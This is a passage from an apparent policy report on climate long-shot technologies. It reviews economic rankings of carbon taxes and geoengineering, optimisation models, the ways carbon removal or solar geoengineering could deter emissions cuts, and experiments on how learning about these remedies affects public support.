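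Bickel and Lane found that using air capture to remove about 20 GtCO2 a year would bring $5.5 trillion of benefits, nearly as much as the first watt of cloud whitening, but would cost almost $30 trillion at $136 a tonne. It would roughly break even at $27 a tonne. The panel still rated research on air capture as good, which makes sense only as a bet on a much lower price.

### How the carbon taxes came last

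The economist Richard Tol wrote the paper on emissions cuts. In *An Updated Analysis of Carbon Dioxide Emission Abatement*, a follow-up for the think tank's 2012 exercise, he says he converted $250 billion a year for ten years into a present value of $2 trillion, then looked for carbon taxes that would cost the economy that much. That cost is the lost welfare and excludes the tax people pay, since governments can spend the revenue.

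Tol tested five taxes. Two lasted only ten years, one in rich countries and one worldwide, and neither returned more than about a cent per dollar. He included them to show that a ten-year climate policy is pointless. The panel ranked the other three, which were global and permanent. It also ranked a $20 tax in rich countries from an earlier paper, although Tol's results suggested that limiting cuts to those countries is needlessly expensive.

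The tax names are misleading because each tax starts at the stated level in 2010 and then rises by 5% a year. The column for 2100 is based on that growth continuing to the end of the century.

| Tax per tonne of CO2 in 2010 | In 2100 | Cost, present value | Benefit per dollar of cost | The same after Tol's 2012 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | about $44 | $0.1 trillion | $1.51 | $8.86 |
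| $3 | about $260 | $2 trillion | $0.26 | $1.53 |
| $68 | about $5,500 | $47.6 trillion | $0.02 | $0.12 |

The $68 tax, which Tol created by extending the worldwide ten-year tax past 2020, would cost almost 24 times the whole budget, so the panel could not have funded it. The $0.50 tax would cost a twentieth of the budget and return $1.50 for every dollar spent. The panel ranked it 13th and rated it very poor, while leaving $140 billion a year unspent. Under the marginal rule, unspent money should go to any option that returns more than a dollar per dollar.

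The results also depended on a very low estimate of climate damage. In his model, Tol put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $0.55, using a 5% discount rate. His 2012 paper noted that the average published estimate at that rate was five times higher. He also corrected for uncertainty and for poor people suffering most, and together these changes raised the benefits about sixfold. That is enough for the $3 tax to pass, but the $68 tax still fails badly. The median of the 311 estimates he collected, which use many discount rates, was about $32 a tonne, almost sixty times the figure in his model.

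Onno Kuik, one of the 2009 reviewers, had already called the ratios a bit low. *Richard Tol on Mitigation, and Two Responses* (Pielke 2009) reprints his reasons. One is that the ratios leave out benefits after 2100, a serious omission for a gas that stays in the air for centuries.

### The critics and Lomborg's defence

Some of the sharpest criticism came from two participants, Kemfert, an economist, and Pielke, a policy scholar. They wrote that geoengineering research has a high potential payoff only in the sense that research on fusion or on turning carbon dioxide into diamonds does. They supported such research but thought the panel had vastly overstated its prospects. They also pointed out that the energy research proposal, which the panel ranked second, had included a low but rising carbon tax. The panel ignored that tax and ranked separate carbon taxes at the bottom.

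Tol went further and called the exercise's conclusions "unsupported". He objected that its format made the panel compare separate projects, when research, geoengineering and emissions cuts each make the others more useful. He argued that companies do most of the later work of improving a technology, and that a credible carbon tax gives them a reason to start. He also argued that if the remedies complement one another and the first unit of each costs almost nothing, no sensible analyst would fund only one.

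Lomborg defended the ranking in Project Syndicate's *The Copenhagen Panic*. He wrote that rich countries had promised in 1992 to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 but missed by 12%, and he thought they would miss their Kyoto target by more. By his account of Tol's work, keeping warming below 2°C with a global tax would cost 12.9% of world output in 2100. He argued that research would be cheaper and easier to agree on, and that if people worried about cloud whitening, it was better to find the risks early.

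That last argument is a good reason to spend 0.3% of a budget on research. The argument about broken promises is weaker, because formal work on technology treaties gives little reason to expect countries to cooperate more readily on research than on cuts. Lomborg's high cost estimate for emissions cuts comes from the most extreme tax in the exercise, and he accepted that carbon pricing could pay for research and help new technologies spread. By then he and his critics were closer than the ranking suggests, and disagreed mainly about how high the carbon price should be.

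### What the optimisation models advise

An optimisation model looks for the combination of remedies, year by year, that leaves people best off over a long period. *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering* (Belaia, 2019) puts all three remedies into a newer version of DICE. It treats removal as an extension of cuts, so the first tonne taken out of the air costs as much as the last tonne of emissions avoided.

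Solar geoengineering has no direct cost in the model, only side effects, and Belaia had to assume their size. She supposed that using enough of it to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide would do as much harm as the warming itself, 2.2% of world output. The harm rises with the square of the amount:

harm = 2.2% of world output × (cooling ÷ warming from doubled CO2)²

Offsetting half the warming therefore does a quarter of the harm, or 0.55% of output.

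In the model, people are best off when emissions cuts, carbon removal and solar geoengineering are used together. Compared with a policy of cuts alone, adding geoengineering lowers the best carbon tax for 2030 by 30%, and adding removal lowers it by 3%. Geoengineering starts at once, alongside cuts, and peaks around 2143, when emissions reach net zero. Removal then lowers the carbon dioxide concentration, so geoengineering can gradually end. This path misses the Paris goal, with emissions rising until 2057 and warming peaking at 3.1°C.

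The formula makes a mix almost certain, because the first small dose of geoengineering does practically no harm. This is Tol's condition for using every remedy. Belaia also tried side effects that rise in proportion to the dose, and geoengineering still had a place, but she did not include a fixed cost such as a war or a diplomatic crisis that even a small dose could set off. The size of the dose depends heavily on the assumed harm:

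| Assumed side effects | Year of net-zero emissions | Peak geoengineering (watts per square metre) | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the main case | 2133 | 1.1 | 3.5°C |
| Main case | 2142 | 2.0 | 3.1°C |
| A tenth of the main case | 2230 | 6.8 | 1.0°C |

If geoengineering's side effects are very mild, the best plan delays net zero by almost 90 years and more than doubles industrial carbon dioxide emissions. The division between cuts and geoengineering therefore depends on how harmful the side effects are, which nobody has measured. Belaia wrote that no real evidence existed for setting this value and deliberately chose a high one.

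The model is also limited as a guide to funding research. It assumes that solar geoengineering and large-scale removal are certain to work from the start, so it can show how to use three finished tools but not how much to spend for a chance of having them.

*A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that question. It uses deep learning only to solve its equations. In this preliminary draft, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, polluting equipment, clean equipment and research. Clean equipment starts out about 17% less productive than polluting equipment. Research raises the yearly chance of a single breakthrough, which begins at 2.5%. The breakthrough could double the productivity of clean equipment, raise it by half or leave it unchanged.

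The planner spends between 2.5% and 3.5% of output on research at the start, depending on how cautious they are. A planner who worries that the estimates may be wrong gives more weight to severe damage and to a late breakthrough. This planner spends substantially more on research and only slightly more on clean equipment, while polluting investment starts higher but falls faster. Research is worth more to them because polluting equipment wears out slowly, clean equipment is expensive to build up quickly, and only a breakthrough changes that.

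This is a reason to spend more on research, but not to stop deployment to pay for it. Clean investment starts about 50% higher than polluting investment and grows to four or five times as much within 30 years.

The level of research spending also needs caution. At the model's starting output of about $81 trillion, it comes to $2.0–2.8 trillion a year, at least 40 times what governments now spend on energy research. But Barnett and colleagues based their starting stock of knowledge on all American research, scaled up to the world, and drew their returns from studies of research in general, so the figure does not estimate how much could usefully be spent on fusion or air capture. The model also includes only one kind of breakthrough, so it cannot help choose between long shots, and it leaves out carbon removal.

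Most importantly, both models leave out politics. In each, one decision-maker runs the world economy, so no country free-rides on another's cuts or research, no industry lobbies for delay, and cuts planned for 2050 happen in 2050. When Belaia's planner lowers the carbon tax by 30%, the cooling that justifies the lower tax is certain to happen. Real governments could lower the tax because they were promised a technology, then find that it doesn't work or that other countries won't allow it.

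## Identify how long shots could weaken emissions cuts

Critics fear that long shots could delay emissions cuts, an effect called mitigation deterrence. This could happen in several ways. Some do harm only if the technology disappoints, but at least one can do harm even if the technology works. Someone judging a climate budget can check for each separately.

### Three types of mitigation deterrence

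In 2020 a researcher at Lancaster University in England sorted the ways that carbon removal could hold back emissions cuts into three types.

"Substitution and failure" harms the climate when a government or company plans future removal in place of emissions cuts and that removal doesn't happen. If the removal was planned on top of the same cuts, its failure leaves the climate no worse than if nobody had promised it.

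"Rebounds" are new emissions that removal itself causes. For example, captured carbon dioxide can be used to push out more oil, as at Petra Nova. Producing each extra barrel stores about 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide underground but leads to roughly 430–570 kilograms of emissions. Net emissions are lower if the extra oil displaces oil that another producer would have sold. Removal that relies on growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon can also lead farmers to clear forest elsewhere.

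"Imagined offsets" can arise without a formal plan. Suppose volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys the credits might each feel free to emit another 100 tonnes. The trees could offset at most one party's extra emissions, so together the four could add 300 tonnes more than the trees absorb.

### How much carbon is at risk

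The estimate for substitution and failure is 50–229 billion tonnes of carbon this century, or 183–840 GtCO2. The Lancaster researcher reached it in three steps:

1. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, reported that paths to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot remove 71–281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. A later comparison of models that included direct air capture found 164–327 billion.
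2. About 70% of that removal replaces emissions cuts. This figure came partly from comparing ordinary paths with very ambitious ones that need less removal, and partly from studies that ran the same model with and without removal.
3. Taking 70% of the lowest figure gives 50 billion tonnes, and 70% of the highest gives 229 billion.

At UNEP's rate of 0.1°C per 200 GtCO2, that much carbon would add about 0.1–0.4°C of warming. This is a deliberate worst case, in which none of the removal happens. If half of it happened, the added warming would halve. The 70% is also uncertain, since the comparison with ambitious paths gave values from 35% to 84%.

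Models replace so many emissions cuts with later carbon removal because they minimize total cost over the century and discount later costs. Removing carbon in 2070 therefore looks much cheaper than closing a steel plant in 2030.

The calculation measures how far climate plans rely on removal, not how much anyone spends on research, and the Lancaster researcher wrote that the results were no argument for halting or reducing research. A grant for direct air capture contributes to the problem only if somebody then counts the hoped-for tonnes towards a target. Research could reduce the risk by showing early which methods fail, or raise it by publicising an attractive cost estimate, as happened with the $94 figure.

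The estimates for the other two types are less reliable. Rebounds come to 25–134 billion tonnes of carbon and imagined offsets to 182–297 billion. Imagined offsets are the largest part of the total in most combinations but have the weakest evidence. The researcher took all the cuts that would cost more than $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide, subtracted the emissions that a 1.5°C budget still allows and those that removal would cover, and counted the rest as at risk. This method can estimate how many cuts people might be tempted to drop, but not how many they will drop.

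All three together come to 371–545 billion tonnes, which would add 0.6–0.9°C at the central estimate of how strongly the climate responds.

### A breakthrough that works can also hold back clean investment

In *Mirage on the Horizon*, Acemoglu and Rafey (2018) describe how a successful technology could backfire when a government can't bind its successors. A minister can promise a high carbon tax for 2040, but whoever is in office then will set the tax. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and Spain went back on its solar subsidies after production costs fell faster than regulators had expected.

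In their model, events happen in this order:

1. Each firm decides whether to pay for clean equipment.
2. Some firms lose their business to newcomers, who inherit any clean equipment for nothing.
3. The government sets a carbon tax equal to the damage done by one more tonne.
4. Firms produce and emit.

A firm buys the equipment only if

(1 − λ) × Ψ(τ) ≥ Γ

where λ is the chance of losing the business, Ψ(τ) is the extra profit from being clean when the carbon tax is τ, and Γ is the cost of the equipment. Because newcomers get part of the benefit, firms invest too little. The government would like to promise an especially high tax to make up for this. Once firms have invested, though, it has no reason to keep the promise, and they know it.

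An invented example shows what a breakthrough does. Each of 100 firms emits one tonne if it stays dirty and nothing if it goes clean. Clean equipment costs $40 and a firm has a 20% chance of losing its business, so it invests only if it expects a tax of at least $50. The air already holds 40 tonnes, and each tonne in the air adds 50 cents to the damage done by the next one. As a result, 40 firms go clean and 60 stay dirty, which brings the total in the air to 100 tonnes and the tax to $50.

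Now a machine removes 10 tonnes at no cost. If firms did not react, the air would hold 90 tonnes, the tax would fall to $45, and clean equipment would earn back only $36 on average. Firms foresee this, so fewer invest. Investment stops falling once ten more firms have stayed dirty, because their extra emissions exactly offset the removal, returning the air to 100 tonnes and the tax to $50.

Society can still come out ahead, because climate damage is unchanged and ten firms have saved $40 each, a gain of $400. Welfare falls only if λ × Ψ is larger than the carbon tax a firm avoids by being clean, which requires clean equipment to be more productive too. Suppose the equipment costs $60, raises output by $70 and comes with a 50% chance of losing the business. The tax that makes firms invest is still $50, but each firm that holds back now saves $60 on equipment and gives up $70 of output, a net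 loss to society of $10.

Solar geoengineering does worse in the model because it makes each tonne less harmful without removing any from the air. If it cuts all climate damage by 10%, the tax returns to $50 only when the air holds about 111 tonnes. The table shows both breakthroughs under both sets of invented numbers, assuming the technology is free.

| Change caused by the breakthrough | Clean equipment only cuts emissions | Clean equipment also raises output |
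|---|---|---|
| Removal of 10 tonnes: climate damage | none | none |
| Removal of 10 tonnes: welfare | +$400 | –$100 |
| Solar geoengineering: climate damage | +$278 | +$278 |
| Solar geoengineering: welfare | +$167 | –$389 |

The result also requires that some firms are still undecided about clean equipment and that the breakthrough is small enough to leave them undecided. A very large one could reduce damage and raise welfare. The government must also lack a cheap way to correct the underinvestment, because a breakthrough would be beneficial if the government could subsidise clean equipment without waste. Lobbying makes a welfare loss more likely, because a government that undervalues climate damage starts out with too little clean investment.

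Acemoglu and Rafey find that the worst outcome occurs when people confidently expect a breakthrough that never comes. In the first invented case, if everyone gives the machine an 80% chance of working, eight fewer firms invest. If the machine then fails, climate damage is $416 higher, more than the $320 those firms saved. If everyone gives it a 5% chance instead, investment falls by only half a firm's worth and damage rises by $25. By this route, a long shot does little harm if everyone recognises it as one. The danger grows as people become more confident in the technology, so a funder who oversells it to win support for its budget makes deterrence worse.

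Carbon markets could also react to removals in advance. Ariadne (2026), a German research project on the energy transition, modelled what would happen if the EU let companies use removals in its carbon market, where they now have to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Permit prices would fall well before the first removals entered the market, because traders would expect them. Even small volumes would be enough to hold prices down. If infrastructure is late, permit prices rise by about 77%, but phasing in up to 40 million tonnes of removals a year would limit the rise to 27%.

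Ariadne presents the lower permit price as a benefit, which it is if the removals are real and cost less than the permits they replace. It expects permits to cost €203 a tonne in 2030 and €353 in 2040 without those delays. Biochar already sells for less than either price, while direct air capture costs far more. If the removals failed, companies would already have passed up cleaner equipment because permits were cheap.

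### Models in which cuts barely change, or increase

In Acemoglu and Rafey's model, each tonne of carbon does more damage when there is more carbon in the air, so removal lowers the carbon tax. *From Gross to Net* (Meier, Quaas and colleagues, 2026) finds that removal leaves the best carbon price largely unchanged, so it displaces few emissions cuts. The same four economists explain why in *Carbon dioxide removal in a global analytic climate economy* (Meier, Rickels and colleagues, 2022). In their model, one more tonne costs the same share of world output however much carbon is already in the air, so removing a tonne doesn't make the next one less harmful.

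Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet slightly less than the one before, but each extra bit of warming does more harm. The usual argument is that these effects roughly cancel out, so each tonne does about the same damage however much has already been emitted. If that is right, removal would not lower the tax by reducing the damage from further emissions, which is the main way it could.

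The remaining effects in the 2022 paper are small. Even when removal is cheap, emissions in the first decade are only about 0.7% higher than without it, partly because removal uses energy. Removal changes the best carbon price in 2100, about $800 a tonne, by only $3. Net emissions are lower with removal throughout.

These results hold only "with an optimal policy in place". Under such a policy, removal gives a planner little reason to cut emissions less, but a government could still use it as an excuse to do so. Not all planning models agree. In *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions*, large-scale removal allows emissions to fall more gradually, and that delay does damage if the removal never comes.

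In Belaia's model, solar geoengineering lowers the optimal carbon price much more than carbon removal does, because it reduces the harm from each tonne emitted. But that model has a single planner for the whole world. In *SolACE*, Meier and Traeger (2022) model regions that act in their own interest and find that solar geoengineering can increase the incentive to cut emissions.

In one simulation, China alone sprays enough sulphur to hold warming at 1.5°C in 2100. Every other region except Russia is better off overall, but for most of them a little more sulphur would do more harm than good. If one of those regions emits an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, China has a reason to spray more. The region would then suffer more side effects, which gives it a new reason to cut its emissions.

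This result depends on the regions being different. In earlier models that Meier and Traeger review, similar countries cut emissions less when geoengineering is available, while countries that suffer different damage may cut more. The result also depends on governments planning several moves ahead on sulphur, which many have not done on coal. The model shows that geoengineering doesn't inevitably weaken emissions cuts, but it is a poor basis for expecting stronger ones.

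### Is the worry a good reason to reject a technology?

In *Overshoot and recover?*, Bourban (2026) uses the term "substitution problem" for the risk that the prospect of carbon removal will weaken emissions cuts. He avoids the term "mitigation deterrence" because the UN climate convention's definition of mitigation includes removal, and he thinks the term makes removal look like an alternative to mitigation. He argues that the belief that cheap removal will exist, even if it never does, is enough to give travellers a reason to keep flying and ministers a way to hide the gap between their promises and their policies.

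Bourban's main objection is that people who put off cuts save money and trouble now, while young people and later generations live with the extra warming if removal fails. According to modelling he cites, avoiding an overshoot of 1.5°C would cost up to 4.8% of world output in the near term, but the economy would more than recover the cost after 2050. He also notes that an emitted tonne raises the carbon dioxide concentration slightly more than a removed tonne lowers it, so offsetting each tonne emitted means removing more than a tonne later. He still accepts that the world will very likely need removal, and says it is too early to tell whether it is replacing emissions cuts.

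In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) had already criticized the general form of the argument as too flexible to guide policy, since seat belts, condoms and health insurance can all encourage people to take more risks. They also trace a long American dispute over "technological fixes", a term that the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg introduced in the 1960s. Weinberg wanted to relieve water shortages with nuclear desalination plants instead of persuading people to use less water. Even he conceded that a fix could replace one social problem with another and could at best buy time.

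Wagner and Zizzamia conclude that dismissing solar geoengineering on moral hazard grounds is often unproductive. They want its opponents to use the idea to draw attention to emissions, hoping for an "inverse moral hazard", where people become more eager to cut them after learning that scientists are considering something so drastic. Wagner and Merk (2018), in *The Hazard of Environmental Morality*, call this "crowding-in". Experiments can test whether people react this way. Wagner and Zizzamia had both worked in Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme, which Wagner helped to found, so they were not neutral about the technology.

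The seat belt comparison is a good argument against banning research. Safety experts recommend belts even if some drivers speed up, because what matters is the size of the effect. The comparison is a weaker answer to Bourban. Drivers who speed up bear much of the added risk themselves, and engineers have tested their belts. A government that delays cuts shifts the risk to people not yet born and relies on technology that nobody has finished designing.

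Wagner and Zizzamia object to rejecting a technology out of hand, while Bourban objects to counting on it. A ministry could satisfy both by funding research on direct air capture but counting the captured CO2 toward its emissions target only after it has been stored.

### New energy sources

Fusion and advanced geothermal plants would prevent emissions rather than remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the prospect of them can discourage other emissions cuts but can't justify emitting now and removing the carbon dioxide later.

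| Mechanism | What to check | Does it apply to new energy sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | Do emissions plans already count on the technology? | Yes, if a plan postpones other clean power to wait for it |
| Rebounds | How much extra energy use or oil production would it cause? | Yes, because cheaper energy raises total use |
| Imagined offsets | Are several parties putting off cuts because of the same tonnes? | Less often, because a plant sells each unit of electricity only once |
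| Lower expected carbon tax | Do investors expect carbon prices to fall because of it? | Yes, but the same goes for any successful emissions cut |

Waiting is the most serious of these risks. A utility that expects cheap fusion power in 2045 may hesitate to build a wind farm that has to earn money until 2055, or may keep a coal plant open for another decade. If fusion misses that date, as it has missed every earlier one, the carbon dioxide from that extra decade of coal will still be in the air. The Lancaster researcher considered promises of carbon removal more harmful than promises of fusion, because the prospect of undoing past emissions makes delay look reversible.

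The effect on the expected carbon tax is a weaker objection to fusion. Acemoglu and Rafey note that their result also holds when another country cuts its emissions. If China emitted ten tonnes less, American firms would expect a lower tax and emit ten tonnes more. A fusion breakthrough that closed coal plants abroad would have the same effect, as would a successful treaty or a boom in solar panels. Because the objection applies equally to every way of lowering emissions, a funder can't use it to choose between them. But it does give governments a reason to protect carbon prices from political reversal, whichever technologies they fund.

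## Weigh the experiments on public support

One way long-shot climate technologies could weaken emissions cuts is by changing what voters support. If people care less about cutting emissions once they have heard of a technical remedy, a government that wants to delay cuts could do so more easily. To test whether hearing of a remedy has this effect on people, researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups, give one group a text about carbon removal or solar geoengineering, and compare the groups' support for climate policy. Lower support among the readers would be evidence of mitigation deterrence, while higher support would suggest the opposite effect, called crowding-in.

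Most of these experiments find no change that researchers can tell apart from chance, and the exceptions go both ways.

### Reading about carbon removal

The main warning comes from *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal...* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017), an experiment in which 984 American adults read about different forms of removal. Reading about some of them made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened supported climate policies less. According to EPIC, the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, this happened with direct air capture and with burning plants and storing the carbon. The effect appeared across the political spectrum but was strongest among conservatives. Reading about mass tree planting did not lower support, and it raised support among conservatives, perhaps because trees seem more natural or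 because people thought trees would remove too little carbon to matter.

The fall in support was indirect, which makes it weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers randomly assigned the texts but not how threatened readers felt, so the link between threat and support is only a correlation. The text could also raise support, for example by reminding people that the climate is in trouble. If feeling less threatened lowers support by two points and the reminder raises it by two, the indirect effect is real, but readers end up no less supportive than people who didn't read the text.

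The same four researchers, including Hart and Campbell-Arvai, later ran another study to find out whether earlier results had conflicted because the studies described carbon removal differently. This time, learning about removal did not reduce support for climate policy, according to the University of Michigan Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*. A funder should give an effect much less weight when the team that found it fails to find it again.

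More recently, Scott-Buechler (2026), in *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,488 American adults. They generally saw carbon removal as an addition to emissions cuts, and expected laws promoting it to reduce the country's fossil fuel use and increase its renewable energy use. These expectations are encouraging, but they don't show whether hearing about removal changes people's own support for cuts, which can fall even while they remain optimistic about removal policy.

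### Reading about solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering might have the opposite effect, because many people find it frightening. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax of $15 a tonne. The tax would cost the average person about $10 a month, and the government would spend the revenue on clean energy, clean air and water, and local communities. Half first read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering, and 68.7% of them backed the tax, compared with 65.5% of the others.

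That gap of 3.2 percentage points could easily be luck. If the summary had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six. Cherry and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age, education and worldview, which raised the estimate to 3.5 points and lowered the probability of a gap that wide arising by chance to one in 25. But they also adjusted for how effective people thought the tax would be, which they asked about after the summary. The summary may have changed those answers, so the adjustment could bias the estimate. The comparison group read nothing, so any paragraph about the climate might have had the same effect as one about geoengineering.

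Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, designed their experiment to avoid such problems. In March 2022 they recruited Americans, 2,284 of whom passed the attention checks. Each participant read three short texts. One was about solar geoengineering, ordinary emissions cuts or racism, and the other two were about abortion and gene editing, to hide the researchers' interest in the climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions on the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities. They could also click on a link to a climate petition.

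| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about emissions cuts | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

The geoengineering text made no statistically significant difference to any of these. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could also rule out changes of more than 5 percentage points in the share of people giving, 6 points in petition clicks, and about 0.2 points in support for the tax.

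The experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Its margin of error includes a fall of about 2.5 percentage points in the share of people who gave, or a sixth of all donors. Support for the tax was also slightly lower among people who read about geoengineering, a difference that chance would produce about one time in twelve. So the experiment is good evidence against a collapse in public support, but weaker evidence against a small drop.

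*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that split 2,509 US residents into four groups. One read a balanced description of solar geoengineering that included its risks, one a message about cutting emissions, one both and one neither. The researchers then averaged each person's support for eight policies, including a carbon tax, fuel efficiency standards and subsidies for renewable energy.

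None of the texts changed average support by a statistically significant amount. Reading both raised it by about 0.05 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. With a gap that small, someone who read both texts would be more supportive than someone who read neither about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had no effect.

Reading the description made people more likely to agree that, without cuts now, the world would probably have to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences (by 0.20 standard deviations). It also made them less confident that technology could solve the problem without large cuts (by 0.14). Both changes are the opposite of what deterrence would require. But they hardly affected people's support for policies, which suggests that most Americans' views on climate policy are too settled for one page of text to change.

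The two experiments also differ on who responds. In the carbon tax study, only people who favour equality over hierarchy, or community over self-reliance, became more supportive. Among those who favour equality, support rose from 79.8% to 86.1%. Antoan and colleagues found no such rise among liberals, and the small increase they did find was among people who had been less worried about the climate. The most likely explanation for this inconsistency is chance, so a ministry shouldn't plan its publicity around either result.

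### The Facebook adverts

Surveys mostly record what people say, but Merk and Wagner measured behaviour in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. In June 2018, they showed about 340,000 Facebook users adverts from a large American environmental group and counted how many "liked" the group's page. Some adverts were about solar geoengineering, while similar ones were about clean technology and oil companies. About 1.9% of the users liked the page, and mentioning geoengineering made almost no difference.

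The researchers ran two more campaigns in spring 2019, both aimed at users interested in the environment. One advert was about cutting emissions. Two described carbon removal or solar geoengineering as something that should not distract people from cuts, and another two described them as ways to limit climate change without cuts. The researchers sought likes in one campaign and newsletter sign-ups, which take more effort, in the other. The table shows the share of people who signed up after seeing each advert.

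| Advert | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Carbon removal, as a distraction from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal, without the need for cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Solar geoengineering, as a distraction from cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering, without the need for cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

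These differences are large, despite the paper's title. Liberals signed up 36% to 57% less often when the advert mentioned either technology, and moderates 33% to 57% less often. The fall among conservatives was not statistically significant. Merk and Wagner accept that the newsletter adverts crowded out engagement with climate action, but they call the overall result null because the campaign for likes showed no consistent pattern.

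The newsletter figures do not prove deterrence, though. The adverts asked for different things. Those that offered a way to avoid cuts invited people to support research on the technology, so a user who wanted emissions cuts as much as ever had good reason to ignore them. Sign-ups fell about as much when the advert warned against being distracted, so people may have lost interest in a longer message about something unfamiliar. The figures do show that an environmental group attracts fewer sign-ups when its adverts bring up these technologies.

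### Wording and messenger

Optimistic descriptions are more likely than balanced ones to weaken support for emissions cuts. In 2019, Kaitlin Raimi, who also worked on both carbon removal experiments, and three co-authors found that reading about solar geoengineering reduced support for cuts when the text presented it as a major solution to climate change. The balanced texts that later researchers used had no such effect.

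Support for solar geoengineering can depend more on who delivers a message than on how it is worded. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) gave 2,123 American voters messages that called it a complement to emissions cuts, a substitute for them or a moral hazard, and varied whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. Hearing from a speaker in their own party raised Republicans' support from 3.48 to 3.85 on a ten-point scale, and Democrats' from 5.54 to 5.95. The wording had little effect.

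The wording and the speaker did little to change which policies people wanted. Republicans most often wanted neither geoengineering nor cuts, whichever message they read. Among Democrats, the substitute message raised the share who wanted geoengineering alone from about 5% to 7%. But every message was about geoengineering, so the experiment can't show what people would have wanted if nobody had mentioned it.

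Carbon removal follows a similar pattern. Scott-Buechler found that an endorsement from an environmental group made people more likely to support a removal law, while one from a fossil fuel company cut the odds of support by about a third, enough to lower support for a law from 60% to 50%. Many Americans therefore suspect the industry's motives, which may limit how much its advertising can reassure them.

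Carbon removal and solar geoengineering may still affect people differently, because removal sounds like cleaning up and geoengineering like a gamble. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it. The only indirect fall in support came from texts on removal, and the clearest rise in alarm came from a text on geoengineering. In the Facebook campaign for likes, adverts offering removal without cuts did significantly worse than the emissions advert among liberals and conservatives, while the matching geoengineering adverts did not. But removal had no effect in the follow-up by Hart and colleagues, and both technologies lowered newsletter sign-ups. None of these experiments tested fusion or geothermal power.

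### Games with a shared loss

Survey respondents decide alone, so surveys don't show how countries react to one another. Economists study those reactions with games played for money, in which groups must pay to avoid a shared loss. The payments stand for emissions cuts.

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, put 120 students into groups of three. Each round, every player received 100 units and could invest some in preventing a loss. From the sixth round on, some groups could also use solar geoengineering for free. Players wanted different amounts of it, too much was as harmful as too little, and the highest dose anyone chose applied to the whole group.

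Both sets of groups started by investing about 48 units per player. Investment later fell, as cooperation usually does in such games, to 32.6 units in groups without geoengineering but only to 41.0 in groups with it. The groups with geoengineering used about 25% more of it than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most.

*Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) describes a game in which the remedy itself was dangerous. The 104 participants played in groups of four, and each group held 200 tokens in total. Each token a player put into a common pot protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so a pot of 100 protected them all. In some groups, if the pot fell short of 100, any one player could trigger a free remedy that would either save all the group's remaining tokens or wipe them out. Everyone knew the odds before they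 contributed.

| Chance that the remedy works | Average pot | Groups that reached 100 | Players who triggered the remedy when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy available | 78 | 8% | – |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 7% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 80% |

Theory predicted that purely self-interested players would pay nothing if the remedy had a 90% chance of working, nothing in most cases if it had a 50% chance, and the usual amount if the chance was lower. The actual players paid more than usual unless the remedy was nearly certain to work.

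Players probably feared that someone else would gamble with everyone's money by triggering the remedy, and filling the pot was the only sure way to prevent it. At 50% odds, only 15% of players triggered the remedy, but if each decided independently, the chance that at least one of four would do so was about 49%.

At 90% odds, the average pot was smaller than with no remedy, although the difference was not statistically significant. Later work makes chance a less likely explanation. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026), the option of geoengineering again generally raised payments, but payments fell significantly as the technology became more effective and its results more certain. Players who stood to gain most from the technology paid less, and those it could hurt paid more.

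For a funder, this means that the risk of deterring emissions cuts could rise as research succeeds. That fits Acemoglu and Rafey's model, in which a technology does little harm while everyone considers it a long shot. The fear that kept players paying also depends on a technology that one party can use and others dread. Solar geoengineering fits that description, but carbon removal doesn't, because one country's carbon removal won't frighten others into cutting emissions.

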